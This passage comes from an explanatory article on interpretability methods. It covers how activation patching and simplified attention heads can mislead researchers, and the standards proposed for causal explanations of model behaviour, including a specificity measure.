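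One direction in the MLP seemed to control nearly half of the preference, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, so the search method can find real signals as well as false ones. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which carries everything passed on at that position, and checking the result in other ways.

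The MLP might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because they could find such a direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Quirke's main tests of heads avoid the problem because they replace a head's whole output and so cannot separate two parts that normally cancel.

### Simplified heads that match only on familiar data

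Researchers also often simplify a head before explaining it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its queries and keys vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a simplified head still matches the original on new kinds of input.

Researchers trained two-layer models to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then simplified a model by keeping only four dimensions of its second-layer queries and keys. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplified head could tell whether a bracket had an odd or even depth, for instance, but lost some of the detail needed to find the right bracket.

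The researchers then trained larger models on Java code. When they simplified one head that seemed to be an induction head, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in other languages. A simplification keeps the directions that vary most in the data used to make it, and a direction that hardly varies there may matter in other data. The three-dimensional heads in Chinchilla carry the same risk, since they worked much worse when the answer labels were random letters.

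A simplified model can also lead people to overestimate the original. When Friedman and colleagues forced the second-layer head to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting.

### Proposed standards of proof

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that patching often supports a weaker claim than researchers make. If changing a set of components changes a model's behaviour on average, the set is one way to control that behaviour, but it may not be necessary, and other sets may work as well. The paper recommends patching in both directions between a normal and an altered run, though this does not rule out other mechanisms.

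Controls must also match the intervention closely. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests claims about how models explain their own answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the signal for a cue had a substantial effect, larger than that of a control that matched only the geometry of the activations. But a control based on shuffled labels, which changed the activations by a similar amount, reproduced most of the effect. In one comparison, the control changed the activations about 1.9 times as much as the real intervention, so their effects are hard to compare.

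Barez and colleagues propose a general standard that asks five things of an explanation:

- It should identify the components that really affect the behaviour.
- It should account for most of the behaviour.
- It should survive changes in wording, settings and random starting points.
- It should pass tests of cause and effect.
- It should help people predict what the model will do.

For the tests of cause and effect, researchers remove the components, then keep only those components, and compare both results with those for random sets of the same size. They also swap activations between inputs and check that the output follows. Finally, they measure how specific the effect is. If *s*(*S*, *B*) is the effect of intervening on components *S* on behaviour *B*, then

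$$\text{specificity}=\frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'}|s(S,B')|}$$

Specificity is a group of heads' effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of their effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. For Qwen's five clock-time heads, the target effect was 1.875 nats and the largest effect on another task was 0.486 nats. With only these two tasks, specificity would be 1.875 / 2.361, or 79%. Adding other tasks on which the heads have any effect would lower it, so the score depends on which controls the researchers choose.

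Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be arbitrary and that running every test could be impractical for large studies. Their protocol also does not specify a same-computation control for the swap test. Without one, L0H0 could seem to carry an instruction to add, because the source answer became more likely.

Redundancy is harder to deal with. Kadem and Zheng point out that common criteria for a faithful explanation assume that removing one component has the same effect regardless of what the others do. Backup heads violate this assumption, so testing one head at a time cannot give them a fixed importance, however good the controls are.
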